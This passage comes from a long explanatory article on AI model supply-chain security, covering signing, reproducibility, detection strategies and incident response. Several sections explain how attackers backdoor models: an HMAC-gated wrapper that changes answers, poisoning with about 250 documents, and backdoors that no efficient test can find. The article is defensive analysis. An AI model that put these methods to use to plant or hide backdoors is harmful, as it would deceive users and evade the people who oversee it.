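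Datasets are harder to check than models because training programs shuffle them and often combine several sources. Sentry adds up the digests of the individual examples from each source. The sum does not depend on their order, so it should match the total the publisher signed even after the data has been shuffled and mixed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, checking took 13% of the time spent preparing data in small batches, compared with 41% when the main processor did the checking. Because the total is complete only after every example has gone through, Sentry can detect poisoned examples only after the model has trained on them. OMS can already list dataset files in a manifest, and Maruseac, who leads the model-signing project at OpenSSF, plans to extend the work to dataset signatures.

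### A signed model with an unsigned wrapper

Many organisations sign only part of what they run. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, August 2026) tested what an attacker can do if the weights are genuine and signed but the surrounding files are not. The targets were the wrapper script, which builds the model's prompt and edits its answer before the user sees it, and a metadata file that holds the wrapper's settings.

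The attacker leaves the weights alone and hides a short marker in the wrapper. The metadata file contains two values that look like ordinary checksums. One, *a*, is an HMAC of the marker, which is a digest that only someone with a secret key *k* can compute. The other, *h*, is the SHA-256 digest of the wrapper's text *W* after a function *N* has removed comments and extra spaces. Each time the model answers, the wrapper tests both:

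```
allowed = [HMAC_k(marker) = a] and [SHA256(N(W)) = h]
```

If both match, the wrapper changes the answer; otherwise it passes the answer on unchanged. The digest check disables the attack if a developer has edited the wrapper's code, much as SUNSPOT checked SolarWinds' source file before replacing it. A reviewer who opens only the metadata sees two meaningless strings, and the weights contain nothing unusual.

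Arif and colleagues tried this on fifteen models, using a change that added a harmless banner to the models' answers. In the main test of five models, the banner appeared in 91% to 100% of answers with no defence. When the defender signed the weights or packages but not the wrapper and metadata, the banner still appeared in 75% to 82% of answers.

A signature on the weights has no effect on an unsigned script, and Arif and colleagues list partial signing as a defence that does not block the attack. They attribute the fifth of attacks that failed to the way programs displayed, parsed or filtered the answers. The wrapper made a subtler change, reordering recommendations, in only 17% of answers because most did not contain a suitable list.

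The hidden trigger is less realistic than the rest of the attack. The wrapper needs a secret key to compute the HMAC, and neither published file contains it, so someone has to supply the key on the computer where the model runs. An outsider who can do that already has some control over the victim's system. A real attacker could leave out the cryptography and publish a wrapper that alters answers, though a reviewer would be more likely to notice it. The experiment is still good evidence that checking only the weights does little to establish what users will see.

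Arif and colleagues state that the attack is "prevented by construction" if the defender signs the whole bundle, including the wrapper and metadata, and verifies it when the model runs. This is right if an honest publisher signed the clean version and the user accepts only that publisher's signature.

OMS can protect any file in the model's folder this way. But a wrapper often belongs to an application that another company built around the model, so it doesn't exist yet when the model's developer signs the folder. The company that runs the application has to make and sign its own manifest. Arif and colleagues also propose a small program that compares the wrapper with a trusted digest before each answer and records which version ran. It added less than 0.5% to the response time, but someone still has to supply a trustworthy digest.

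### Which hubs and developers sign models

NVIDIA introduced model signing in NGC, its online catalogue of AI models and software, in July 2025, according to Sigstore. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Google experiment with signing on Kaggle, its website for sharing models and datasets. The author uploads a model as usual, and the site signs it in the author's name, then checks the signature and shows visitors that the model is signed. Access controls limit who may sign for an organisation, which would make it harder to pass off a model under a false company name, as a researcher did on Hugging Face in 2023.

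This is easy for authors, but users cannot tell from a signature made at upload whether someone altered the model between training and upload. The site also confirms the author's identity, makes the signature and reports the result, so an intruder who controlled the site could sign an altered model in the author's name. In the case study, Maruseac advises signing a model when it is trained and verifying it at every use.

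IBM signs models in its Granite family itself, and users verify them by hand. Users have to download the complete weights, make sure they have not added, removed or changed any files, install the tool and run a command that includes IBM's signing identity. The command excludes only two Git paths, so it also checks the configuration and templates.

Users do not have to verify a model's signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* leaves them to choose between verifying a model themselves and relying on the hub. Because the signature is a separate file, a program without OMS support will load an altered model without any warning. A company that wants to require verification has to build it into its own systems. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that validates signed models in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines.

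Sigstore also designed the tool so that hubs such as Hugging Face could sign or check models at upload, and frameworks such as PyTorch could sign a model whenever a developer saves it. When version 1.0 came out, Red Hat still described integration with Hugging Face as a future possibility.

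## What a file hash cannot show about a model

A model that passes an OMS check has the files its publisher signed, but the check does not show how the publisher produced the weights. With ordinary software, an outsider can often verify how a program was built by recompiling the source code and comparing digests. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) argues that this does not work for AI models, because repeating a training run produces different weights.

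### Why training runs differ

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each of which involves adding up many numbers. Processors round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. A computer that kept only three significant digits would calculate (1000 + 4) + 4 as 1000, because it would round 1004 down to 1000 both times, but it would calculate 1000 + (4 + 4) as 1010. Graphics processors keep more digits, but they still round, and their threads finish in an order that varies from run to run. Each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so a tiny difference can grow over millions of steps.

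Suppose an attacker breaks into a laboratory's training cluster and makes it produce a model with a backdoor. The laboratory's systems sign the weights and a record of the training run as usual. An investigator who repeats the training on clean machines gets a different digest, but this would have happened without the attack too, so the mismatch does not show tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that in-toto and SLSA only shift the user's trust to whichever system signed the record.

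Training can be made reproducible, so calling it "inherently non-reproducible" is too strong. According to *DASH* (2026), companies increasingly train in a deterministic mode that gives identical bits on every run, although it can cut speed by up to 37.9%. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) says that DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, has an end-to-end deterministic training system. *CertiSum* (2026) deals with identical results across different hardware platforms and ways of dividing the work. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls bit-exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem".

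For most users the conclusion still holds in practice. To repeat a large training run, an outsider would need the developer's data, code and settings, and a comparable cluster. Even a perfect match would only rule out tampering with the run itself. If the training data contained poisoned documents, both runs would use them, just as two build servers produce the same backdoor from the same malicious source code.

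Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking the repeatable stages separately. If a company converts fernchat, an invented model, to a more compact number format, anyone with the original weights and the same converter can repeat the conversion and compare digests. Only the training step would then depend on a signed record. They also suggest testing whether a repeated run falls within an expected range of results, but a range wide enough for ordinary variation might also include the results of a backdoored run. Hardware that signs a statement about the program it ran could also help, but not yet at the scale of the largest training runs.

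### The code behind a model, and four gaps

Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects to show how much software an AI system depends on. The set covers every job from collecting data to serving answers. They used a language model to suggest candidates and kept those with documented use in production. The 48 projects directly list 4,664 packages. Including indirect dependencies raises the count to 11,508 packages and the total to about 392 million lines of code. Dependencies add nearly four lines for every line in the projects the operator chose.

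One company would probably not run all 48 projects, so the total is high for a typical system. But the count leaves out the indirect dependencies of C and C++ components. Either way, nobody could review this much code by hand.

The paper's main argument concerns four things that operators of AI systems cannot reliably do.

| Gap | What operators cannot do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Confirm independently that a model is what its producer claims | A backdoored model from a compromised training cluster has a valid attestation |
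| Versioning | Lock all the parts of a system to versions that work together | An engineer updates the model that prepares documents for searching but keeps the old search index |
| Observability | Notice a change in behaviour and trace it to one part | Answers get worse after staff re-index the documents, tighten a filter and edit the prompt in the same two weeks, and no error appears |
| Traceability | List everything that went into a model and everything made from it | Researchers find illegal images in a dataset, and nobody can list the models trained on it |

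Hashes can help with versioning if the operator records them for parts that engineers have tested together. They don't help a company that rents a model over the internet, because the company never receives a file to hash and the provider can change the model. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Customers could not go back to the earlier version.

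A SLSA record can already list a digest for each of several inputs, so it seems overstated to claim that in-toto and SLSA cannot represent a model with several parents, such as one that merges the weights of two others. Developers still have to agree on what to record, and many have commercial or legal reasons to keep their training data secret.

### Poisoned training data

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. An outsider can create one by planting documents that a developer will later collect as training data. The developer then trains and signs the model in good faith, so every hash and signature is genuine.

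*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents an attacker needs to poison a model. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and the other half, all from the two smallest sizes, on about 10 or 40. Into the training data they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each contained the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

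The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length for that model.

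Further experiments gave similar results. The team resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours. A backdoor more useful to an attacker, such as one that makes a coding agent steal passwords, might take more poisoned documents. Developers also train a model further before release, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage survives that training. In the German experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The experiments also assumed that the poisoned documents were already in the training set,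 but a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. The study is strong evidence that a larger training set gives little protection by itself, but Souly and colleagues do not claim to have demonstrated a complete attack.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A company that trains a model for someone else can plant a backdoor more easily. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for judging loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The paper proves that in some settings no efficient test can tell such a model from one without a backdoor.

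The proof applies to any model if the bank can only submit inputs and read the answers. The firm adds a component that treats the fine detail of each input as a possible digital signature and checks it with a public key. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the firm wants. To find an input that triggers the backdoor, the bank would have to forge a signature. An inspector who could read the model's internals might notice the extra component.

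The paper also has a construction that withstands an inspector with all the weights and the training data, but only for simple models. One type, called random Fourier features, compares the input x with many random vectors g. For each it computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where b is a random offset, and a weighted sum of these values decides the answer. The dishonest firm chooses vectors that look random but share a hidden property: for a secret vector k, g·k is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle:

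```
cos(2π(g·(x + k) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))
```

Every term changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, and a refusal becomes an approval. To distinguish these vectors from truly random ones, the inspector would have to solve the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. Its presumed difficulty rests on lattice problems related to those behind the new quantum-resistant signatures. If someone found an efficient algorithm for Continuous Learning With Errors, the proof would no longer hold.

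The firm uses the agreed data and training algorithm, and cheats only when it picks the random numbers. A signed training record that listed the data and code by digest could therefore be accurate in every detail. The paper suggests that the bank supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers generate them together.

These results do not directly cover today's large language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) says the construction that remains undetectable under full inspection needs a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution. Later researchers extended the idea to language models, but with a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 paper left open whether such backdoors are possible in models generally.

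Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a weakness in the cosine construction: an outsider can manipulate the model more effectively without the key than the firm can with it. They also show that in certain deeper networks, even a tester with unlimited computing power could not reliably detect a backdoor. This stronger result requires a first layer of fixed random weights, among other restrictions. Unlike the cosine construction, this backdoor lets its owner find distinct inputs that the model treats as almost the same.

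Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the cosine version of the backdoor with ordinary numerical software in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored model and a clean one. This suggests that an attacker would not need specialised cryptographic tools.

Backdoors planted by poisoning are harder to hide. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of training examples. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can train a trigger detector the same way. Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the attacker's models recognised it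 with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides did no better than guessing, so the attacker had no working backdoor.

The defender first needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and access to the weights does not guarantee finding them. Kaneko's result is therefore most useful after someone has noticed an attack. For fairly simple triggers, however, an existing search method found enough examples without the attacker's help.

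Sometimes a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some pairs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u and y − u, then for the sum of the two results. An attacker who corrupted the answer to x + y cannot predict which numbers the program will receive instead. The method works for machine learning tasks whose correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical patterns, such as a linear function. Nobody has shown that it works for a general-purpose language model.

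According to the 2022 paper, anyone who uses a model from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor. This is a good reason to check who signed a model, even though a signature cannot rule out a backdoor.

### Records and scans for training

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes that developers hash every document before training. They would combine the digests in a Merkle tree, as Rekor does with its log entries, and sign the root. A signed statement about the finished weights would then include the digest of the statement about the data. In Sharif's example of 15 million documents, a developer could use about 24 digests to prove that one document was in the set, without revealing the others.

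Proving a document was absent would require the full list, because this kind of tree has no short proof of absence. The signed root also does not prove that the developer trained on those documents and no others. Sharif published the proposal as an individual's draft for an internet standard and described no implementation, so there are no results for any model. The draft expired in October 2026.

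AIBoMGen, a prototype from Ghent University (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026), has a third party run the training and write the record. A developer submits a dataset, a starting model and settings. The platform trains the model in a locked-down container, where the developer cannot run other code. It then hashes the inputs and outputs, records the software environment, and signs an AI bill of materials together with an in-toto record of the job.

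The prototype handles only classification and regression models built with TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework. Generating the bill of materials took about 0.4 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The longer runs made more passes over the same data, so the platform had no more to hash. Hashing a language model's training data would take far longer.

AIBoMGen can detect a change to any file whose digest it recorded. Its security evaluation covers types of attack but gives no detection counts. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that a poisoned dataset in a valid format "will evade detection". The developer also supplies the starting model, which could already contain a backdoor, and the bill of materials would still list that model's digest correctly.

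Nathanson, Lee and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory lost confidence in bills of materials as a security measure after trying them (*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, 2025). They first designed a detailed form for people to fill in by hand. When they used it for Meta's Llama 3.3 models and the laboratory's own AI platform, many questions required information that was unpublished or that nobody could verify. They concluded that a list of components could not show how those components might combine to create a vulnerability.

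Their replacement, AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), runs automated checks on a model and saves the results as evidence. In a test on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, AIRS blocked a file in an unsafe format and a weights file with one altered byte. These checks are useful, but a safetensors-only rule and an OMS signature would have caught the same two files.

AIRS also includes a probe for signs that a model was trained on particular texts. In a test with 30 items, the probe scored 0.646 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.512 in a control test. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught half of the contaminated items. But the control figure was 26.7%, when guessing should catch about 5%, so the sample was too small to conclude much from. Nathanson and colleagues treat the probe as a way to choose what to examine next.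 AIRS can also record backdoor test results, but the paper reports none.

### Narrowing the suspects and recalling models

None of these systems can show that a model is safe. Their defenders can argue that a record is still worth keeping if it narrows the list of suspects after an attack and identifies which models to recall.

The Ultralytics case supports the first part of this reply, since investigators used the attestations to trace the attack to the project's build workflow and then to its poisoned cache. Training records could help in the same way. If the digests show that a laboratory trained on exactly the dataset its supplier published, investigators can stop looking for tampering in the laboratory's storage and examine the dataset.

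In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. It recommended ending distribution of models trained on the dataset where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could automate this recall, because no software connected the dataset to the models made from it. If each model had come with a bill of materials that named its datasets and parent models by digest, a search could have listed the models to recall.

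Such a list would have gaps. Resizing an image or trimming a text changes its digest, so developers would also have to record the digest of the original. The list would omit models without a bill of materials, and a hub that withdraws a model cannot delete copies people have already downloaded. Even a partial list would have been better than none, and AIBoMGen suggests that producing the records need not slow small training jobs much.

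The reply works best when an outsider has attacked an honest developer, because the developer has good reason to keep an accurate record. It is weaker against a dishonest trainer, who can leave out a dataset or, like the bank's contractor, write a true record that omits how the random numbers were generated. A recall also cannot begin until someone discovers the harm, and the owner of a backdoor can delay the discovery by using it rarely.

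## When a check fails: from hash mismatch to response

ATT&CK's advice on detecting tampered software used to be brief. *DET0730 Detection of Supply Chain Compromise* (2025), Y-Security's copy of MITRE's text for industrial control systems, is typical. It tells defenders to check the hashes of programs they receive and scan downloads for malware, but not what to do if a hash doesn't match.

In October 2025 MITRE replaced such notes with detection strategies. SecurityWeek explains that a strategy is a general approach to detecting one technique, and its analytics are detailed rules for particular platforms. MITRE says the release had 691 strategies and 1,739 analytics for company networks. Some of the old notes, including the industrial one, at first changed only in format.

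### Three detection strategies for T1195

The strategy for T1195 as a whole is DET0537, which MITRE sets out in MITRE's *Behavioral detection for Supply Chain Compromise* (2025). On Windows, a security team looks for these events in order:

1. New software or an update arrives from an unusual source, or its signature or hash does not match.
2. The installer writes programs to unexpected folders or replaces signed files.
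3. When the software first runs, it loads unsigned or oddly signed components, or starts other programs.
4. The computer may then connect to an address it has not contacted before.

By default, the team links an installation to what the software does on its first run if the two happen within two hours of each other. The team can change this period, list trusted publishers and update servers, and set the score at which a combination of signs raises an alert. The Linux and macOS analytics follow the same order but use different logs.

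Two of the sub-techniques covered earlier have similar strategies. MITRE's *Compromised software/update chain* (DET0309, 2025) deals with finished applications, and its *Supply-chain tamper in dependencies/dev-tools* (DET0009, 2025) deals with packages and developer tools.

| Strategy | Technique | First event | Default period | Main lists to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DET0537 | T1195 | Software arrives from an unusual source or fails a signature or hash check | 2 hours | Trusted publishers and update servers |
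| DET0309 | T1195.002 | An installer or updater starts and writes program files | 90 minutes | Approved signers and update servers |
| DET0009 | T1195.001 | A package manager or developer tool downloads files | 90 minutes | Approved registries, and the developers' machines and build servers to watch |

In DET0309 and DET0009, a signature problem is a later sign that adds to the evidence. This suits packages, since most are unsigned. DET0009 also covers installation scripts, and a team can limit it to engineering machines to reduce false alarms.

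The default periods are too short to catch an attacker who waits. SUNBURST, the SolarWinds backdoor, waited about two weeks before it contacted its servers, so a rule with a two-hour or 90-minute period would not have linked that traffic to the update. SUNBURST also had a valid SolarWinds signature, so a team that had listed SolarWinds as a trusted publisher might have suppressed the alert. A longer period would catch more such attacks, but it would also link more unrelated events.

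DET0009 might have caught the torchtriton package. The malicious program sent DNS queries to a server the attacker had specified, and the Linux analytic looks for first-time connections to unfamiliar addresses. But the program ran only when a user's code imported triton, which could be more than 90 minutes after installation. None of the three strategies helps much with altered model weights, which need not cause any of these events.

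### Five results of a check

A program that reports only "passed" or "failed" omits most of what a responder needs to know. A signature check has at least five possible results, and each can have an innocent or hostile cause.

| Result | Usual innocent cause | Usual hostile cause |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | An honest publisher made an ordinary release | An attacker got in before the publisher signed the file |
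| Invalid | The download stopped early, a program changed the line endings, or the publisher edited a file and forgot to sign again | Someone altered the file after the publisher signed it |
| Missing | The publisher does not sign, or a mirror left out the separate signature file | An attacker uploaded the file with a stolen token, or removed the signature to avoid a failed check |
| Expired or revoked | The certificate ran out after the publisher signed, or the publisher retired an old key | A thief signed with an old or stolen key |
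| Valid, but from an unexpected identity | The project renamed its repository or changed its build workflow | An attacker signed the file from a lookalike account |

A valid signature is easy to mistake for proof that a file is safe. SolarWinds' customers received malicious updates that carried valid signatures, and MITRE records that the hacking group APT41 also gained access to production environments where it could add malicious code to legitimate, signed files.

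A missing signature on PyPI means very little if the project has never signed anything, but it is a good reason to stop if the project signed its last twenty releases. The last two malicious Ultralytics releases had no attestations, although the project's own workflow normally produced them.

Expired certificates and revoked keys should be handled differently. An expired certificate is normal with Sigstore, and the verifier only has to confirm from the log that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. If a publisher revokes a stolen key, signatures from before the theft may still be valid. The verifier needs an independent record of when each signature was made, because a thief can write any date into a file.

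### From a refused file to the risk register

Suppose a company's server downloads fernchat, the invented chat model, from a mirror. The signed manifest lists the chat template's digest as c85d…1e36, but the downloaded template has the digest 40f2…d97b. The company could respond in nine steps. In a small company, one person may fill several of the roles.

1. Refuse to load the model. The loading program does this automatically, under a rule that the security team wrote in advance. An engineer with a deadline should not be able to switch the rule off alone.
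2. Quarantine the files. The program moves the whole folder to storage from which nothing can run. If any of the files has already run, the on-call engineer decides whether to disconnect the server.
3. Preserve the evidence. The engineer saves the rejected files, their digests, the signature file, the download address and the server's logs. Many people's first reaction is to delete the download and try again, which may destroy the only copy of what the mirror sent.
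4. Compare the files with an independent copy and the transparency log. A security analyst gets fernchat from another source, such as the publisher's own site, and looks for recent entries under the publisher's identity in Rekor. If the second copy matches the manifest, the fault lies with the mirror or the download.
5. Classify the event. The analyst decides whether it looks like an accident, a publisher's mistake or an attack. Comparing the two templates line by line may settle this quickly, since a missing last line suggests a broken download and an added instruction to the model does not. An incident lead confirms any suspected attack.
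6. Find every system that holds the bad digest. The people who run the company's software inventory search for 40f2…d97b, and the incident lead decides which machines to take offline.
7. Revoke and replace credentials. If the altered files ran, the incident lead orders new passwords, keys and tokens for everything they could have read, and the owner of each service makes the change.
8. Notify others. The incident lead tells the publisher and the mirror's operator. Lawyers and senior managers decide what to tell customers and regulators.
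9. Update the risk register, the company's list of known risks and the people responsible for them. The manager who owns the risk records the cause and decides what to change, for instance by no longer using that mirror.

The digest search in step 6 finds only identical files. If an engineer has already copied the bad template into a larger file, that file has a different digest, so the team also has to search by model name, version and download source. When a publisher discovers an attack first and releases the digest, as PyTorch did, customers can start at step 6.

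The order matters most in step 7. Responders should disconnect infected machines before revoking tokens, because some malware from May 2026 reacts to a revoked token. They also need to replace every exposed credential, since a missed one can let the attacker back in, as the security company Aqua found after an incomplete rotation.

### When to load a file anyway

A program fails closed if it refuses to load files it cannot verify, and fails open if it loads them anyway. Failing open is hard to defend after a digest mismatch, because the file is not the one the publisher signed. Even if the cause is harmless, a damaged file may not work properly.

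The case for loading a model anyway is stronger if the check could not finish. Suppose a hospital needs to restart a model that helps doctors read scans, but the verification program cannot reach the log server. If the files still match the digests that the hospital recorded after the last successful check, nobody has changed them since, and loading the model adds little risk. If the hospital was about to install a new version, it can keep using the old one until the server is back. Programs that store the log proof with the file can check it offline, so an outage should rarely force this choice.

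An urgent security fix is harder to handle, because waiting leaves a known vulnerability open, but installing an unverified fix could let an attacker in. A manager responsible for the risk might reasonably allow installation on a few machines without internet access until the check works again. The person who wants the update should not approve it.

Companies also need a rule for publishers who have never signed their models. A company that refused all unsigned models could use very little of what is on Hugging Face. It could instead accept safetensors weights after a scan, record their digest and refuse to load them if the digest changes. Each exception should have an end date, so that someone has to review it.

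### Ten harmless failures a day

Most failed checks in a large company will have nothing to do with an attack. Suppose a company makes 20,000 checks a day, and 0.05% fail for harmless reasons:

```
20,000 × 0.0005 = 10 harmless failures a day
10 × 365        = 3,650 harmless failures a year
```

Suppose ten broken downloads a day fail the hash check. If an analyst spends half an hour on each, this takes five hours a day. If one real attack a year also causes a mismatch, only one failure in 3,651 is an attack, and analysts who have seen thousands of broken downloads may well dismiss it.

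A second download helps distinguish attacks from harmless failures, because random damage gives a different digest almost every time, while a tampered file gives the same wrong digest again. Suppose the wrong digest repeats in 2% of harmless failures, mostly because a publisher forgot to sign again, and in 90% of attacks. The company can then run the repeated cases in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Suppose 5% of the harmless ones and 80% of the attacks do something suspicious there, such as contacting an unknown server.

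| Evidence | Harmless cases a year | Attacks a year | Chance that a case is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch alone | 3,650 | 1 | 0.03% |
| Same wrong digest on a second download | 73 | 0.9 | 1.2% |
| Suspicious behaviour in a sandbox as well | 3.65 | 0.72 | 16% |

An analyst can investigate four or five cases a year thoroughly. But the extra tests also filter out 28% of the attacks, such as those in which the mirror sends the bad file only once. The company should therefore use the extra tests only to decide which cases to investigate first, and keep refusing all ten files a day. These invented figures assume that repeated digests and suspicious behaviour are unrelated, both among harmless failures and among attacks.

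DET0537's later signs appear only after software has run. A program that fails closed prevents both the attack and those signs, so the analyst has to run the software in a sandbox to observe them.

MITRE's newer text for industrial systems, *Detection of Supply Chain Compromise* (2025, revised October 2026), is also designed to limit false alarms. One of its checks compares an installed program's hash with the checksum its vendor published. The text restricts alerts to software that breaks a rule, such as a list of approved signers or hashes, and only when the event involves industrial equipment or leads to an action that could affect it. MITRE also tells operators to suppress alerts about vendor-signed software. That is sensible for a factory with few analysts, but it would hide an attack like the one on SolarWinds. Operators would do better to give signed software a lower priority and still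 record what it does.

### A gate that allows, quarantines or blocks

Software can make some of these decisions. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a "promotion gate" that every model, dataset, package and container must pass before a company uses it for training or deployment.

The gate uses two sets of claims. Training claims describe how the model was made, including the data, code, software versions, settings and hardware. Release claims cover what users need to know to run it safely, such as its file format, whether it contains code, its scan results and the permissions it needs. Each training claim goes into an in-toto statement with the model's digest, and the publisher signs the statement through Sigstore. The release claims go into a bill of materials.

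The gate first checks the file format and makes sure loading the file cannot run code. It then verifies any signatures and attestations, and scans packages and model files. For high-risk files, it can also use results from a sandbox. It allows, quarantines or blocks the file, and records the reasons.

Tan and colleagues describe a team that downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing, so that someone can convert it to a safe format or ask the publisher for a signature. If a sandbox test shows unexpected programs or network connections, the gate blocks the model.

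Quarantine is a good response to a missing signature because it does not treat every unsigned file as an attack. The permission claims can also help limit the damage from a malicious file that gets through the gate. If a publisher states that its model needs no internet access, the company can block that access.

Tan and colleagues have not yet reported any tests of the gate. They plan to recreate the PyTorch attack on a private registry and to try the gate on backdoored models and on malicious models that the MalHug researchers collected. For each attack, they will count the steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly on this measure, so their planned count of false alarms on clean files is just as important.

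The number of quarantined files could be the main obstacle. Few publishers on Hugging Face sign their models, so a strict gate would send nearly every model to a human reviewer. The gate could also admit a backdoored model if a dishonest publisher signed it properly.

### Scoring the remaining risk

An entry in a risk register usually includes a score, which often depends on who fills in the form. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, try to make scores repeatable by calculating them from evidence such as configuration files and published checksums. An assessor grades each security control from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). A program then works out how well the controls support each mitigation that MITRE's ATLAS catalogue recommends:

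```
strength = min(weakest required control, strongest alternative control)
```

For example, suppose a mitigation requires version locking (scored 3), published hashes (scored 1), and either a bill of materials (scored 0) or vulnerability scanning (scored 2). The either/or requirement counts as 2, the higher of its two scores, so the mitigation's strength is 1, the lowest score among its requirements. If the mitigation is essential against an attack technique and no other essential mitigation is weaker, the technique gets a feasibility score of 2 out of 3. If the mitigation's strength were 0, the technique would get 3, the worst score.

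Huang and colleagues applied this to five open-source AI projects, including Ultralytics, and 54 ATLAS techniques. They could assess only 15 of their 62 controls, because public repositories do not show things like staff procedures. A control with no visible evidence scored 0. None of the projects had a bill of materials.

They next recalculated the results as if each project had top marks on up to eight of the controls, including version locking and published hashes. The total scores fell by 7% to 18%, but every project still had at least one technique at the worst level because those eight left out some essential controls. They also actually added an automatic bill of materials and a code scan to copies of the model-serving programs KServe and vLLM. In each copy, only one of the 54 techniques moved to a lower level.

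Huang and colleagues used an automated solver to look for contradictions in the rules, such as a stronger control that makes an attack more feasible. It found none in 302 checks. This shows that the calculation is consistent, but not that the scores reflect real danger. Huang and colleagues do not claim that the scores predict how often attacks occur.

The scores still depend on human judgement. Two assessors who graded the same two projects agreed exactly on 18 of 30 grades and were within one level on 29. In both projects they disagreed about whether the developers had published hashes for their releases. The scores also depend on the scoring rules. When Huang and colleagues treated every control as required, all 54 techniques got the worst score in all five projects, before and after the improvements.

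This method suits the last step of the response, when a manager wants to know whether a change has reduced the risk since the previous quarter, but it cannot help an analyst decide whether a particular mismatch is an attack.

### Government guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025. In March 2026, agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US added their names to a longer version. The directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the main additions, including advice on quarantining data and testing model performance.

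*Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, as issued by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), recommends checksums, hashes and digital signatures for data, models and software, but warns that these checks cannot reveal changes made before publication. It advises organisations to keep outside data on isolated systems until they have tested it, and to keep a register of approved model versions. It also recommends bills of materials and an incident response plan for the AI supply chain, but leaves each organisation to work out the plan's steps.

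The advice on reproducible builds is too optimistic for large models. Developers would release a model's components with build instructions, so that users could make the final model themselves and verify it with a checksum. This works for converting a model between formats, but few outsiders could repeat a full training run.

Under the guidance, which is not binding, organisations should make sure that their suppliers report incidents. A company can make this a condition of its contracts. Reporting is now a legal duty for many products sold in the European Union.

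### Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The reporting rules in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act have applied since 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). They require manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, and severe incidents that affect the security of their products, including products already on the market. Most of the Act's other requirements take effect on 11 December 2027.

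A supply chain attack can easily count as a severe incident. Mondaq's legal guide *Ready, respond, report* gives the example of an attacker who compromises a manufacturer's channel for releasing security updates. The reporting time limits start once a prompt initial assessment has made the manufacturer reasonably certain that a reportable event has happened. A single hash mismatch would not normally be enough for that certainty, but a company cannot delay its assessment to gain time.

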